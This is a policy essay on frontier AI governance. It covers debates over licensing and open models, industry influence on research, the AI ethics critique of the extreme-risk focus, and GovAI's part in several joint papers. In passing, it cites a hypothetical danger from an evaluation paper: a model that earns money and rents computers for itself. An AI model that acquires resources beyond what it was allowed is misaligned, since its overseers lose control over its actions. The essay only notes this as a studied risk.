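Howard also doubted that governments could enforce such rules. He argued that thieves can easily copy a model and that volunteers could train one by combining their gaming computers over the internet, so regulators might have to monitor personal computers. He acknowledged that the volunteer training would be difficult to organise. His precedents, Folding@home and SETI@home, used volunteers' computers for scientific calculations, which does not show that volunteers could train a leading AI model.

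### Regulating use instead

Howard wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI rather than license its development. Anyone who used a general-purpose tool to cause harm would be liable, but its maker usually would not. High-risk uses such as medicine would face stricter rules. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need safety checks first. Governments would also protect likely targets, for example by making it harder to print dangerous DNA. He suggested that developers publish information about their data and models, much as food companies print nutrition labels, and that governments hire more experts so they could rely less on industry.

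His case against regulating development depends on the claim that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. But he also expected people to steal powerful models, and a developer with poor security makes theft easier even before it releases anything. Liability may not deter someone who is willing to cause a catastrophe. Protecting laboratories and other targets could help, but only against attacks someone has anticipated.

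Power can also become concentrated without licences. Howard noted that none of the major commercial models of July 2023 could be downloaded, although no law prevented their developers from releasing them. A licensing requirement could make this worse by stopping others from building an open alternative.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that competition authorities act against companies that abuse their dominance, that governments support wide access to low-risk AI, and that officials be required to wait before taking jobs at companies they had regulated. These safeguards could limit high prices and conflicts of interest, but none would give outsiders full access to the strongest models, which was the essay's main subject.

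Howard contrasted the regulation paper with the 2018 report on malicious uses, whose recommendations he thought humble and cooperative. He overstated the difference, because the 2018 report also suggested studying central access and restricted sharing, both of which leave developers in control of their models.

### The dispute over open models

The two sides agreed that open models have large benefits. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that open models make AI cheaper to use and let academics study large models, which helps the public hold developers accountable. But they thought developers should perhaps hold back potentially dangerous models until they could show that release was safe, much as computer security researchers keep a flaw secret until the affected company can fix it.

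Howard replied that no open model could meet this condition. Even if a developer trained one exactly like an approved closed model, anyone could retrain it for another purpose. If he was right, a temporary delay would become a permanent ban. Security researchers can publish a flaw after the company has fixed it, but nobody can fix every downloaded copy of a model. Anderljung and his co-authors did leave open the possibility of later release, since they expected models to become less risky as society improved its defences.

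A ban on open release would cost little to a company that sells access to closed models, and could protect it from competitors that give theirs away. The regulation paper had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft but none from Meta, whose LLaMA model it used as an example of proliferation. This fits the view that the paper served particular companies, but the author list doesn't show who was invited or who declined.

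Supporters of open models also argue that these models are safer. Howard quoted researchers at Stanford and Princeton who had told the US government that outsiders can find security flaws in open models more easily. He also cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who listed five risks of letting only a handful of companies build the best models. If many products depend on the same model, one flaw could affect all of them, and people could get the same bad result from each one. A few companies would also decide what speech was acceptable, influence public opinion and be able to capture their regulators.

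The argument from scrutiny is strongest for flaws that defenders can fix quickly and weaker for a model that can help design a virus, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than downloading a model. The disagreement is largely about whether wide access would help defenders more than attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among the questions they couldn't answer.

Support for open models can also be self-interested. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed said industry had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by seeking a broad exemption for open-source models.

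### What studies of industry influence have found

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with that of tobacco companies, which had paid for research on the basic science of cancer and on causes of lung disease other than smoking. They looked for financial ties between large technology companies, including OpenAI, and computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 academics whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from these companies. Of the 33 in this group who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had received such money, and the number with financial ties rose to 32 when they included earlier jobs, internships and funding during graduate study.

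They also examined 17 commentary articles in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI, and found that ten had at least one author with past or present financial ties to these companies.

These figures show that ties were common at four elite universities, but not that the money changed what anyone wrote. The researchers counted an internship years earlier as a tie, and they couldn't determine the funding of 118 other academics. Abdalla and Abdalla did not accuse the companies of intending to influence research. They noted that the tobacco companies' intentions had become clear only when lawsuits revealed internal documents. They worried that academics who need grants may choose questions that funders like, even if nobody asks them to.

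Wei and colleagues studied influence on policy more directly by interviewing 17 experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The table shows the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
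| Advocacy | Lobbying through meetings, dinners and other events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who in turn influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or sharing only favourable examples | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige or technical reputation of company leaders | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or paying for coverage | 7 |

A joint paper could help a company set the agenda or influence academics, but the interviewees' examples of agenda-setting were mostly workshops, warnings about competition with China and companies' own safety policies. A former congressional staffer said companies could support people who already agreed with them, "rather than paying them to change their view". A company could benefit from making an academic co-author's views better known even if the co-author was independent and sincere.

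Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said developers weren't yet trying to build barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason could stop applying once they did. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the study didn't cover ways in which industry influence might benefit the public.

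The former staffer also suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, since they would avoid new spending while competitors had to catch up. This could apply to several recommendations in the joint papers, such as red teaming, which a growing number of labs were already doing in 2020.

Some interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. Howard proposed much the same rules because he wanted to spread power more widely. But a large developer could support them because they would move legal duties from the developer to its customers.

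Later work also supports the fear of weak rules more than the fear of licences. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator for AI, but acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed news articles from around major AI events for *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* and found 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common justifications they found included claims that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors would have little reason to make such claims.

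### What this view predicts

If joint papers mainly serve the largest developers, those companies would likely support the rules their staff proposed, especially rules that they already follow and their competitors don't. They would likely oppose rules that would hurt them more than help them, such as liability for harm, duties on products they already sell, or audits by people who could stop a release. They would also likely try to weaken the papers' proposals as these become law, for example by asking for exemptions.

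Licensing is the most useful test of this view, because the classic theory of regulatory capture predicts that established companies will want it. If the labs supported binding licences that smaller competitors opposed, that would be good evidence for the view. If the labs opposed licences once a legislature seriously considered them, that would suggest they cared more about avoiding rules than about keeping competitors out.

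## The AI ethics critique of the extreme-risk focus

Arguments about licensing mostly concern what future models might do, which many AI ethics researchers think is the wrong place to start. They study how AI already affects people, through discrimination in hiring, police surveillance or changes to working conditions, and ask who should be held responsible for the harm. In their view, the joint papers, especially those of 2023, mainly advanced the priorities of a movement concerned with extreme risks.

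Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced the disagreement to different views of why AI systems go wrong. AI safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, which leads the system to learn something its developer didn't intend. AI ethics researchers are more likely to blame the society that produced the system. For example, if a company whose past employees were mostly men trains a program to pick job applicants who resemble them, the program can do exactly what the company asked and still be unfair.

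Critics argue that extreme risks are speculative, that concern about them takes attention from present harms, that the people AI affects have little say in the agenda, and that the term "frontier AI" favours developers. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

### The charge of speculation

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, thinks AI poses many dangers but sees no evidence of an existential threat. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) quotes him contrasting that threat with systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance, which researchers have shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced. It also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who took part in the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, calling the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary".

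This is hard to settle by calculation. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses AI to kill 50,000 people, the average is 500 deaths a year, which would justify a lot of spending on prevention. If the chance is one in 100,000, the average is half a death a year. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes that would show which figure is closer, whereas an auditor can count a face-recognition system's mistakes. The survey that Shevlane and colleagues cited shows what some AI researchers believed about catastrophe but doesn't measure the risk.

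However, Sharkey was objecting to existential risk, while Shevlane and colleagues use a much lower threshold, with examples of extreme risk that start at tens of thousands of deaths. Wars and pandemics have killed that many people without AI, so one can ask whether AI makes such events more likely without believing that machines might wipe out humanity.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres tried to explain why powerful people care so much about hypothetical future AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings with technology, and longtermism, which makes the far future a moral priority. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their argument. They trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence to these ideologies, which they trace in turn to the British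 and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They conclude that discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build such systems, and that people in it use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

The history of an idea is a reason to ask who chose the questions in the joint papers, but it isn't evidence of whether a model could help someone make a virus. The acronym TESCREAL also groups people who want to build powerful AI quickly with people who want to slow it down. Torres has replied that the two groups' visions of the future are nearly the same, but even if that is true, they want different laws. The regulation paper bases its case on public safety, so someone who rejects longtermism could still accept it.

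*Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends limited speculation. It recommends considering only futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about current AI and the society that will use it. The 2018 report roughly met this standard by looking no more than five years ahead. The standard is harder to apply to some dangers in the evaluation paper, such as a model that earns money and rents computers for itself.

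The charge that AI cyberattacks are speculative has weakened since 2023. Anthropic reported cases in 2025 and 2026 of hacking run largely by AI, so anyone who called such attacks imaginary was mistaken. But the reported damage was far below the evaluation paper's examples of extreme harm, and these cases provide little evidence about biological weapons. Other Anthropic cases, such as the systems for monitoring dissidents, support the ethics researchers' argument, since surveillance is one of the present harms that critics wanted governments to address.

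### Whether the papers neglected present harms

The second claim, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes isn't available for people AI is already harming, many of them from marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller describe the result as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a future danger.

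In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson observed that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had also just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. The cuts fit the distraction argument but don't prove it, because technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time. Lazar and Nelson argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which considers the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself, could limit both the current dangers of AI and the future dangers of more advanced systems.

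The four joint papers differ a good deal on this point. The distraction argument fits the 2020 report poorly, because the report proposed bounties for finding bias, tools for protecting privacy and audits that could cover either.

The criticism applies most to the evaluation paper. It excluded structural risks and the risk that a model does an important job badly, which together cover much of what ethics researchers study. An example of the second is a face-recognition system that identifies the wrong suspect. Shevlane and colleagues left such failures to existing tests, but tests protect people only if someone is required to run them and act on the results. The regulation paper tried to solve this problem for extreme risks.

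The regulation paper called for urgent action on existing systems too, so critics who say it dismissed present harms are wrong. But its detailed proposals are for frontier models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover a small program that helps a court assess defendants, however biased the program was.

### What experiments on public opinion have found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried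 about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks.

Hoes did not seem to want to defend people who worry about existential risk. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result but complained that she had called their concern "sci-fi doom" when announcing it. She and Gilardi were also careful not to overstate what they had shown. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

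Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, reached a similar conclusion about what worries the public. They argued that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, and found in message tests that concern rose when people read about harms closer to their own lives, such as job loss or damage to mental health.

These studies are good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias. But the critics are at least as worried about what editors, legislators and funders do. Researchers choose the headlines in an experiment, whereas a newspaper editor with room for one story about AI has to choose between extinction and a biased benefits system, and readers can't respond to a story the editor leaves out. AlgorithmWatch argued in *AI Safety Summit* that something like this happened in 2023,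 when most reporting on the summit repeated its emphasis on frontier risks. It thought that catastrophe appealed to journalists, and that the well-resourced organisations promoting the subject were often connected to technology companies.

A legislature's time is limited in the same way. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends seven on frontier models, it has three left for all other AI issues, whatever voters care about. Public surveys can't show how the committee would otherwise have spent those seven days.

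Warnings of catastrophe can reduce the share of grant money spent on present harms while increasing the amount, because total funding can grow. Suppose a funder spends $8 million of its $10 million AI budget on present harms. The warnings persuade it to raise the budget to $15 million and spend 60% of that on present harms. The share falls from 80% to 60%, but the amount rises from $8 million to $9 million. If the budget had stayed at $10 million, the same change in share would have cut the amount to $6 million. To test the distraction argument, researchers would need to know what funders would have done without the warnings.

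Extreme risks seem to have reached the political agenda. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, noted that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had repeated an extinction warning from the non-profit Center for AI Safety in a speech to the European Parliament. Policymakers later moved away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Less attention to extreme risks doesn't necessarily help people who face discrimination, since governments may turn to economic growth instead.

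### Do the two groups work together?

Roytburg and Miller looked at co-authorship for signs of the split between AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their keyword count, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both.

They then mapped the co-authorship links between authors who had written at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same category. The two groups were also further apart in the network than chance would predict. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with an expected 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

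Roytburg and Miller's other results make the divide look less severe. Of the 4,564 authors they mapped, 51% counted as mixed, so most people who published repeatedly had used the vocabulary of both fields. They also stressed how few people connect the groups, since the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the groups. But the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. A few prolific people connect almost any large network of co-authors, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

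The study also doesn't measure money or attention. Two of its 12 conferences specialise in ethics and the social effects of AI, which would raise the number of ethics papers, so the nearly equal totals are weak evidence that safety research hadn't crowded out ethics research. The study also excluded preprints and industry reports, the form in which the joint papers appeared. It is better evidence that the two groups often work separately than that either takes resources from the other.

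### Who gets to set the agenda

If safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, a group that recruits through its own contacts will probably leave out one of the two fields. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have formed such a group, an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Members meet through online forums and career advice, make forecasts about AI, write research papers and run prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take a job at an AI company because of it, and later use research from the community's forums at work. Large donations have helped the community grow, and its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

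The joint papers' author lists partly fit this description, since the same few institutes recur and several authors moved between them and the labs. That could happen in any small specialised field, and many of the 2020 report's 59 authors worked on subjects such as chip security or privacy and may not have shared the community's values. But when people who already agree about what matters choose a workshop's subject and guests, others may have no chance to question those choices.

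Some people who want safer AI share this worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks by building their own intellectual world.

Most of these discussions leave out the people on whom companies and governments use AI. A report from the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society on a workshop co-organised by Lazar called community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much work on AI safety, and said they might bring significant knowledge. A tenants' group, for example, may hear that a screening program is rejecting applicants for no good reason long before any researcher studies the program. The report did not specify what role these groups should play. One participant, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, suggested that companies would first have to reveal more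 about how they develop AI, so that the public could see where to intervene.

Of the critics' four claims, this one has the most support in the joint papers, which had already conceded much of it. The organisers of the 2020 report's workshop regretted how narrow its guest list was, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted consumer representatives to help set standards. But asking for more people to take part in a future process doesn't give them a say in its purpose.

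### The dispute over "frontier AI"

Some critics object even to the term "frontier AI". Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called on people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connected the word "frontier" with land grabs and gold rushes, and argued that Americans had long treated the idea of a frontier as permission for imperialism and exploitation. On this reading, the term implies that AI companies are pioneers working where the law doesn't yet apply.

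Stilgoe went further and wrote that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 report, asked him for a source. Ó hÉigeartaigh understood that people had used the term earlier, but the first proper definition he could find was in the 2023 regulation paper. Most of that paper's authors came from outside OpenAI.

Making Science Public found "frontier AI" in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese. That March, China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". In 2019, Chinese researchers used the phrase in an article about medicine. In these early examples, the phrase meant little more than advanced research.

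Anderljung and colleagues made danger part of the definition of frontier AI in July 2023, and the British government soon adopted the idea. By September it had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, explaining the new name in almost the same words that Anderljung and two co-authors had used in a summary of their paper two months earlier. Stilgoe was therefore wrong about who coined the term, but OpenAI staff had helped write the paper that the government's definition came from.

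Companies used the word "frontier" differently. On 26 July 2023, less than three weeks after the regulation paper appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the responsible development of frontier models, which they defined as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. This definition depended only on capability, so developers could call their models "frontier" as a boast, even though the regulation paper had used the word for models that might endanger the public and needed stricter rules.

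In *‘Frontier AI,’ Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues objected that officials described frontier AI as a turning point for humanity, while the initiatives of 2023 produced mostly voluntary commitments and codes of conduct. The researchers thought officials had spent too much time on testing and too little on who controls the technology and who benefits from it.

The word can't have caused all of this. Governments could just as easily have adopted weak rules for "advanced AI", and the regulation paper used its own term to argue for duties that companies might dislike. There is also a practical case for such a word. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on an effective altruism forum, calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that governance shouldn't focus only on them. This warning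 addresses part of the critics' objection, since a law that covers only frontier models would leave out older or smaller systems that companies and governments already use.

### Could the same measures serve both groups?

One response to the critics is that the two groups need not compete. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict over priorities and solutions but finds significant overlap in what people want from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should judge on its merits every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy.

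Some people don't want the field of AI safety to expand. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called it absurd to put the survival of civilisation and the diversity of generated pictures under one name. Some people on the other side also distrust the term. When Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said in November 2023 that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", many people welcomed her mention of present harms. But Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that her speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI". De, Lima and Zou (2026) give some reason for his unease in *What is Safety?*. They studied AI companies' public documents and concluded that the way companies write about safety helps establish their authority and legitimacy.

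AI ethics critics and researchers focused on extreme risks may find it easier to agree on practical measures than on a shared vocabulary. An independent auditor with access to a company's model and records could check both whether the model treats job applicants fairly and whether it can help someone design a virus. The auditor would need different experts for each task, but the same legal right of access, protection for confidential material and freedom to publish unwelcome results. A database of incidents could likewise include both a wrongful arrest and a cyberattack. The 2020 report proposed both measures without requiring readers to decide which harms matter more.

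But agreeing on the measures doesn't settle their purpose. If a law gives auditors access only to models above a compute threshold, and only to look for catastrophic capabilities, it does nothing for people who have lost a job or a benefit because of a smaller program. If companies have to report only incidents that kill people or cause enormous damage, the incident database will not include unfair rejections, however many there are. The critics therefore care more about the details of a law than about whether it mentions audits.

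### Signs to look for in later laws

If the papers mainly advanced the movement's agenda, one would expect laws that draw on them to focus on catastrophes involving the most powerful models and leave out discrimination, surveillance and working conditions. Such a pattern alone would be weak evidence, because a legislature can address those subjects in other laws. The evidence would be stronger if legislators dropped a bill on present harms to make time for one on frontier models, or if funders moved grants from present harms to frontier models.

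The labs' reaction to strict rules would help distinguish this view from the view that the papers served the largest developers. A company promoting its own interests would support only the extreme-risk rules it could tolerate, while people who sincerely fear a catastrophe would keep pressing for strict rules even after the labs opposed them.

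## Who convened the papers and the part of GovAI

Only one of the four joint papers supports the common claim that GovAI organised them, and it does so only partly. If the claim were true, one small non-profit would have had a large role in setting the agenda that AI ethics critics object to.

### Who led each paper

GovAI may have been founded too late to have organised the Oxford workshop of February 2017, which led to the 2018 report. Its annual reports trace its work back to 2016, but its researchers told the US government in 2023 that it began in 2018. None of the report's 26 authors lists GovAI as an employer on the title page. Seven list the Future of Humanity Institute, including Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, and Allan Dafoe, who founded it according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). Garfinkel and Dafoe contributed to the report but did not lead it. The report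 lists its authors in order of contribution, with Brundage first, Avin second, Jack Clark of OpenAI third, Garfinkel sixth and Dafoe seventh.

By 2020 much of the leadership of this work had moved to OpenAI. Two of the second report's five corresponding authors worked there, and a third, Jasmine Wang, did part of her work on the report there. The other two were at Cambridge. Five of the 59 authors listed the Future of Humanity Institute, which then housed GovAI, as an affiliation. Brundage and colleagues listed the names after the first five roughly in order of contribution, ending with Markus Anderljung, who is now GovAI's director of policy and research.

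Google DeepMind led the evaluation paper. Ten of its 21 authors worked there, including the first, Toby Shevlane, and the last, Dafoe. In many sciences the last author is the senior researcher who oversaw the work, though Shevlane and colleagues did not explain their order. Two authors, Garfinkel and Anderljung, came from GovAI. GovAI may also have been linked to the February 2023 workshop on dangerous capabilities, because one of the workshop's three organisers, Anne le Roux, had been GovAI's head of partnerships. She left for Anthropic in early 2023, and it is unclear whether she had already moved when the workshop took place.

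The claim fits the regulation paper best. Both corresponding authors, Anderljung and Anton Korinek, listed GovAI among their employers. But Anderljung and colleagues credited six people with convening the group and setting the paper's direction, of whom three were lab staff and two were GovAI researchers. Besides Anderljung and Korinek, they were Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

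GovAI wrote that "several of our researchers participated" in writing the paper, but did not claim to have organised it. It chose the paper as one of three pieces of highlighted research, and listed the evaluation paper among more than 60 outputs that its researchers had written or contributed to. Anyone who found both papers there could easily conclude that GovAI had organised them.

### What a convenor decides

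The people who organise a joint paper can influence it in at least four ways. They choose the question, and a group that meets to discuss how governments should regulate frontier AI will probably spend little time on whether frontier AI is the right thing to regulate. They also choose who takes part. Whoever writes the draft decides which objections change the argument and which are only mentioned briefly. The organisers also choose the reviewers and can ignore their comments.

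The papers record some of these choices better than others.

| Choice | 2018 report | 2020 report | Evaluation paper | Regulation paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Organisers, then a vote on countermeasures | Organisers, though the group later narrowed it | No breakdown of roles | Six named authors |
| Guests | Attendees named, but not who chose them | Organisers; the corresponding authors later recruited more people | Workshop organisers named, but not guests | Six named convenors, but no guest list |
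| Drafting | Brundage, Avin and others | Five corresponding authors, with specialists for some parts | No breakdown of roles | Mainly Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe |
| Review | Attendees and other experts | Outside reviewers for some parts | 22 people thanked by name | 35 people thanked by name |

None of this shows who turned down an invitation, whom the organisers considered and left out, or which comments the authors rejected. Jeremy Howard's objections to the regulation paper are an exception, because he published them and readers can compare them with the final text.

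Seven people co-wrote both 2023 papers. In the evaluation paper, Shevlane and colleagues also thanked four of the regulation paper's other authors for comments: Barnhart, Brundage, Eric Horvitz and Jonas Schuett. Eleven of the regulation paper's 24 authors had therefore helped write the evaluation paper or commented on it. Anderljung and colleagues in turn thanked Shevlane, Dafoe, Garfinkel and Clark. Colleagues who know a subject well often make the best reviewers, but they are unlikely to question a premise they share.

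### From Oxford institute to independent non-profit

After GovAI left Oxford University in 2021, it worked under a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, which was closely associated with effective altruism. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes legal responsibility for a project and often handles its administration. In early 2024 GovAI was still preparing to leave Effective Ventures.

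GovAI completed the separation later that year. According to GovAI, it set up an American charity that controls a British non-profit company and took over the operational work that Effective Ventures had done. GovAI's advisory board became a formal board of directors, with the power to oversee the organisation.

The change of board matters more for the joint papers than the legal structure does. Dafoe stayed on the advisory board as its president while he worked at Google DeepMind, so when both 2023 papers appeared, a senior employee of one lab was also advising the non-profit that had helped write them. He left the board in 2024. None of the five directors GovAI named in its report for 2025 was listed as working for a lab. Two of them, Helen Toner and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-wrote both the 2018 and the 2020 reports.

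GovAI has grown quickly since the separation. It had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 and 40 at the end of 2025, including visiting researchers. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to London, partly to be closer to policymakers.

### Who moved where

By May 2024, Dafoe was Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. Le Roux became chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who had managed GovAI's research and fellowships, also left for Anthropic. Lennart Heim, who studied how governments could use control over computing power, went to the think tank RAND but kept an affiliation with GovAI.

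After Oxford and OpenAI, Leung went into government. By November 2025, when she spoke at a GovAI event, she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The regulation paper suggested a waiting period for officials joining companies, but this would not have applied to Leung because she moved from a company into government.

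People have also come to GovAI from companies and governments. Sam Manning, who studies AI's effects on workers, had done research at OpenAI. Schuett had interned on Google DeepMind's public policy team and had advised the British government. GovAI lends staff to other institutions as well. Anderljung spent part of 2022 at the UK Cabinet Office, and others have since worked at the government's technology department, the AI Security Institute and the OECD.

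More people probably move between organisations through GovAI's training programmes than through changes in its own staff. Its fellowships last three months, and its research scholars stay for a year. The annual reports name some of the places fellows and scholars went next.

| Report for | Government | Think tanks and other non-profits | Companies and industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) | AI Now Institute, Demos, RAND | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
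| 2024 | UK technology department, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | Demos, French Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, RAND | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, US Senate | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, SafeAI Forum | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Frontier Model Forum |

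Google DeepMind is the only company on all three lists. But the lists are examples, probably chosen to impress, so they can't show whether more people join companies than governments. GovAI reported that about 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. One early fellow went to the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of large technology companies, so the programme does not lead only to places that share GovAI's priorities.

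The programmes also give GovAI some say over who enters the field. It received 670 fellowship applications in 2023, 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report puts the number of fellows that year at 74, but a later page gives 81, which matches the reported 125% increase from 36 the year before. If the application and fellow counts cover the same groups, GovAI accepted about one applicant in 220. Even a slight preference for people who think about AI in a certain way could then greatly affect who gets in.

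### What GovAI does now

GovAI's research team grew from 11 people to 17 during 2025. GovAI reported more requests for advice that year, including from AI companies writing safety and security policies and from government bodies writing public policy. It expects much of its risk management work in 2026 to cover how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

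In 2024 GovAI gave some companies feedback on their safety frameworks and also designed a rubric for grading such frameworks. If it graded a framework it had helped improve, it would partly be grading its own advice. GovAI did not name the companies when it described this work, so outsiders can't tell how likely that is.

GovAI has also published work that companies may not have welcomed. Its researchers raised concerns about policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model. Such policies could start the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described. In another project, GovAI considered how independent reviewers could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

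Its subjects have also broadened. One study estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks done by an American company's workers, or 47% if companies partly built the models into their other software. A randomised trial found that AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. A report found little overall difference between the cost of a data centre in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates.

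Severe risks remain a large part of the work. Luca Righetti, then at GovAI, estimated what might happen if AI helped many more science graduates make dangerous viruses and plan attacks with them. In his scenario, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 extra deaths a year on average. The forecasters and experts who reviewed the estimate reached similar central figures but were very uncertain. Critics of speculation have found this kind of calculation missing, though his still rests largely on judgement.

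The wider range of topics only partly addresses the AI ethics critique. GovAI now seriously studies job losses, one of the present harms that worry critics. But none of the publications it listed for 2025 mentions discrimination, policing or surveillance in its title.

### A broker or a network

GovAI's supporters can describe it as an independent broker between governments and AI labs, which each know things the other needs but don't fully trust each other. A non-profit that sells no AI can bring them together, and more effectively if its staff have worked in both. Two recent events fit this description. In November 2024, GovAI and the AI Security Institute held a conference on safety frameworks for about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society. A year later, a British minister spoke at a GovAI event alongside people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stanford.

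Sceptics can describe the same events as meetings of one network whose members have different employers. For the 2023 papers, they have the better case. GovAI's founder was the last author of the evaluation paper, people who had worked together in Oxford now represented several organisations, and nearly half of one paper's authors had written or reviewed the other. Some authors had been colleagues for years, so agreement among the eight or ten institutions on a title page is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached its view separately.

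The case is less clear for GovAI today. It is a separate legal entity, none of its listed directors is a lab employee, and its research is broader. But it still gets much of its influence from being useful to companies, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

Brundage, Leung and Dafoe may have taken their agenda to the companies instead of getting it from them. All three were working on AI governance at Oxford before they joined labs, and the 2018 report had already discussed licensing access to AI and monitoring computing hardware. That would favor the view that the papers advanced a movement's priorities over the view that they served the largest developers. But a lab would have had little reason to hire people whose proposals it thought would ruin it.

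## Who paid and what the papers disclosed

Labs paid the salaries of their staff who co-wrote the joint papers. Many of the other authors worked for institutes that depended on donors, some of whom had invested in a lab or sat on its board.

These interests don't all favour the same policies. An employee may suffer if a new rule hurts the company. A researcher who depends on grants has a reason to study what donors care about, which may include strict rules for labs. A donor who owns part of a lab could gain from rules that favour it, even if the researchers don't know about the investment.

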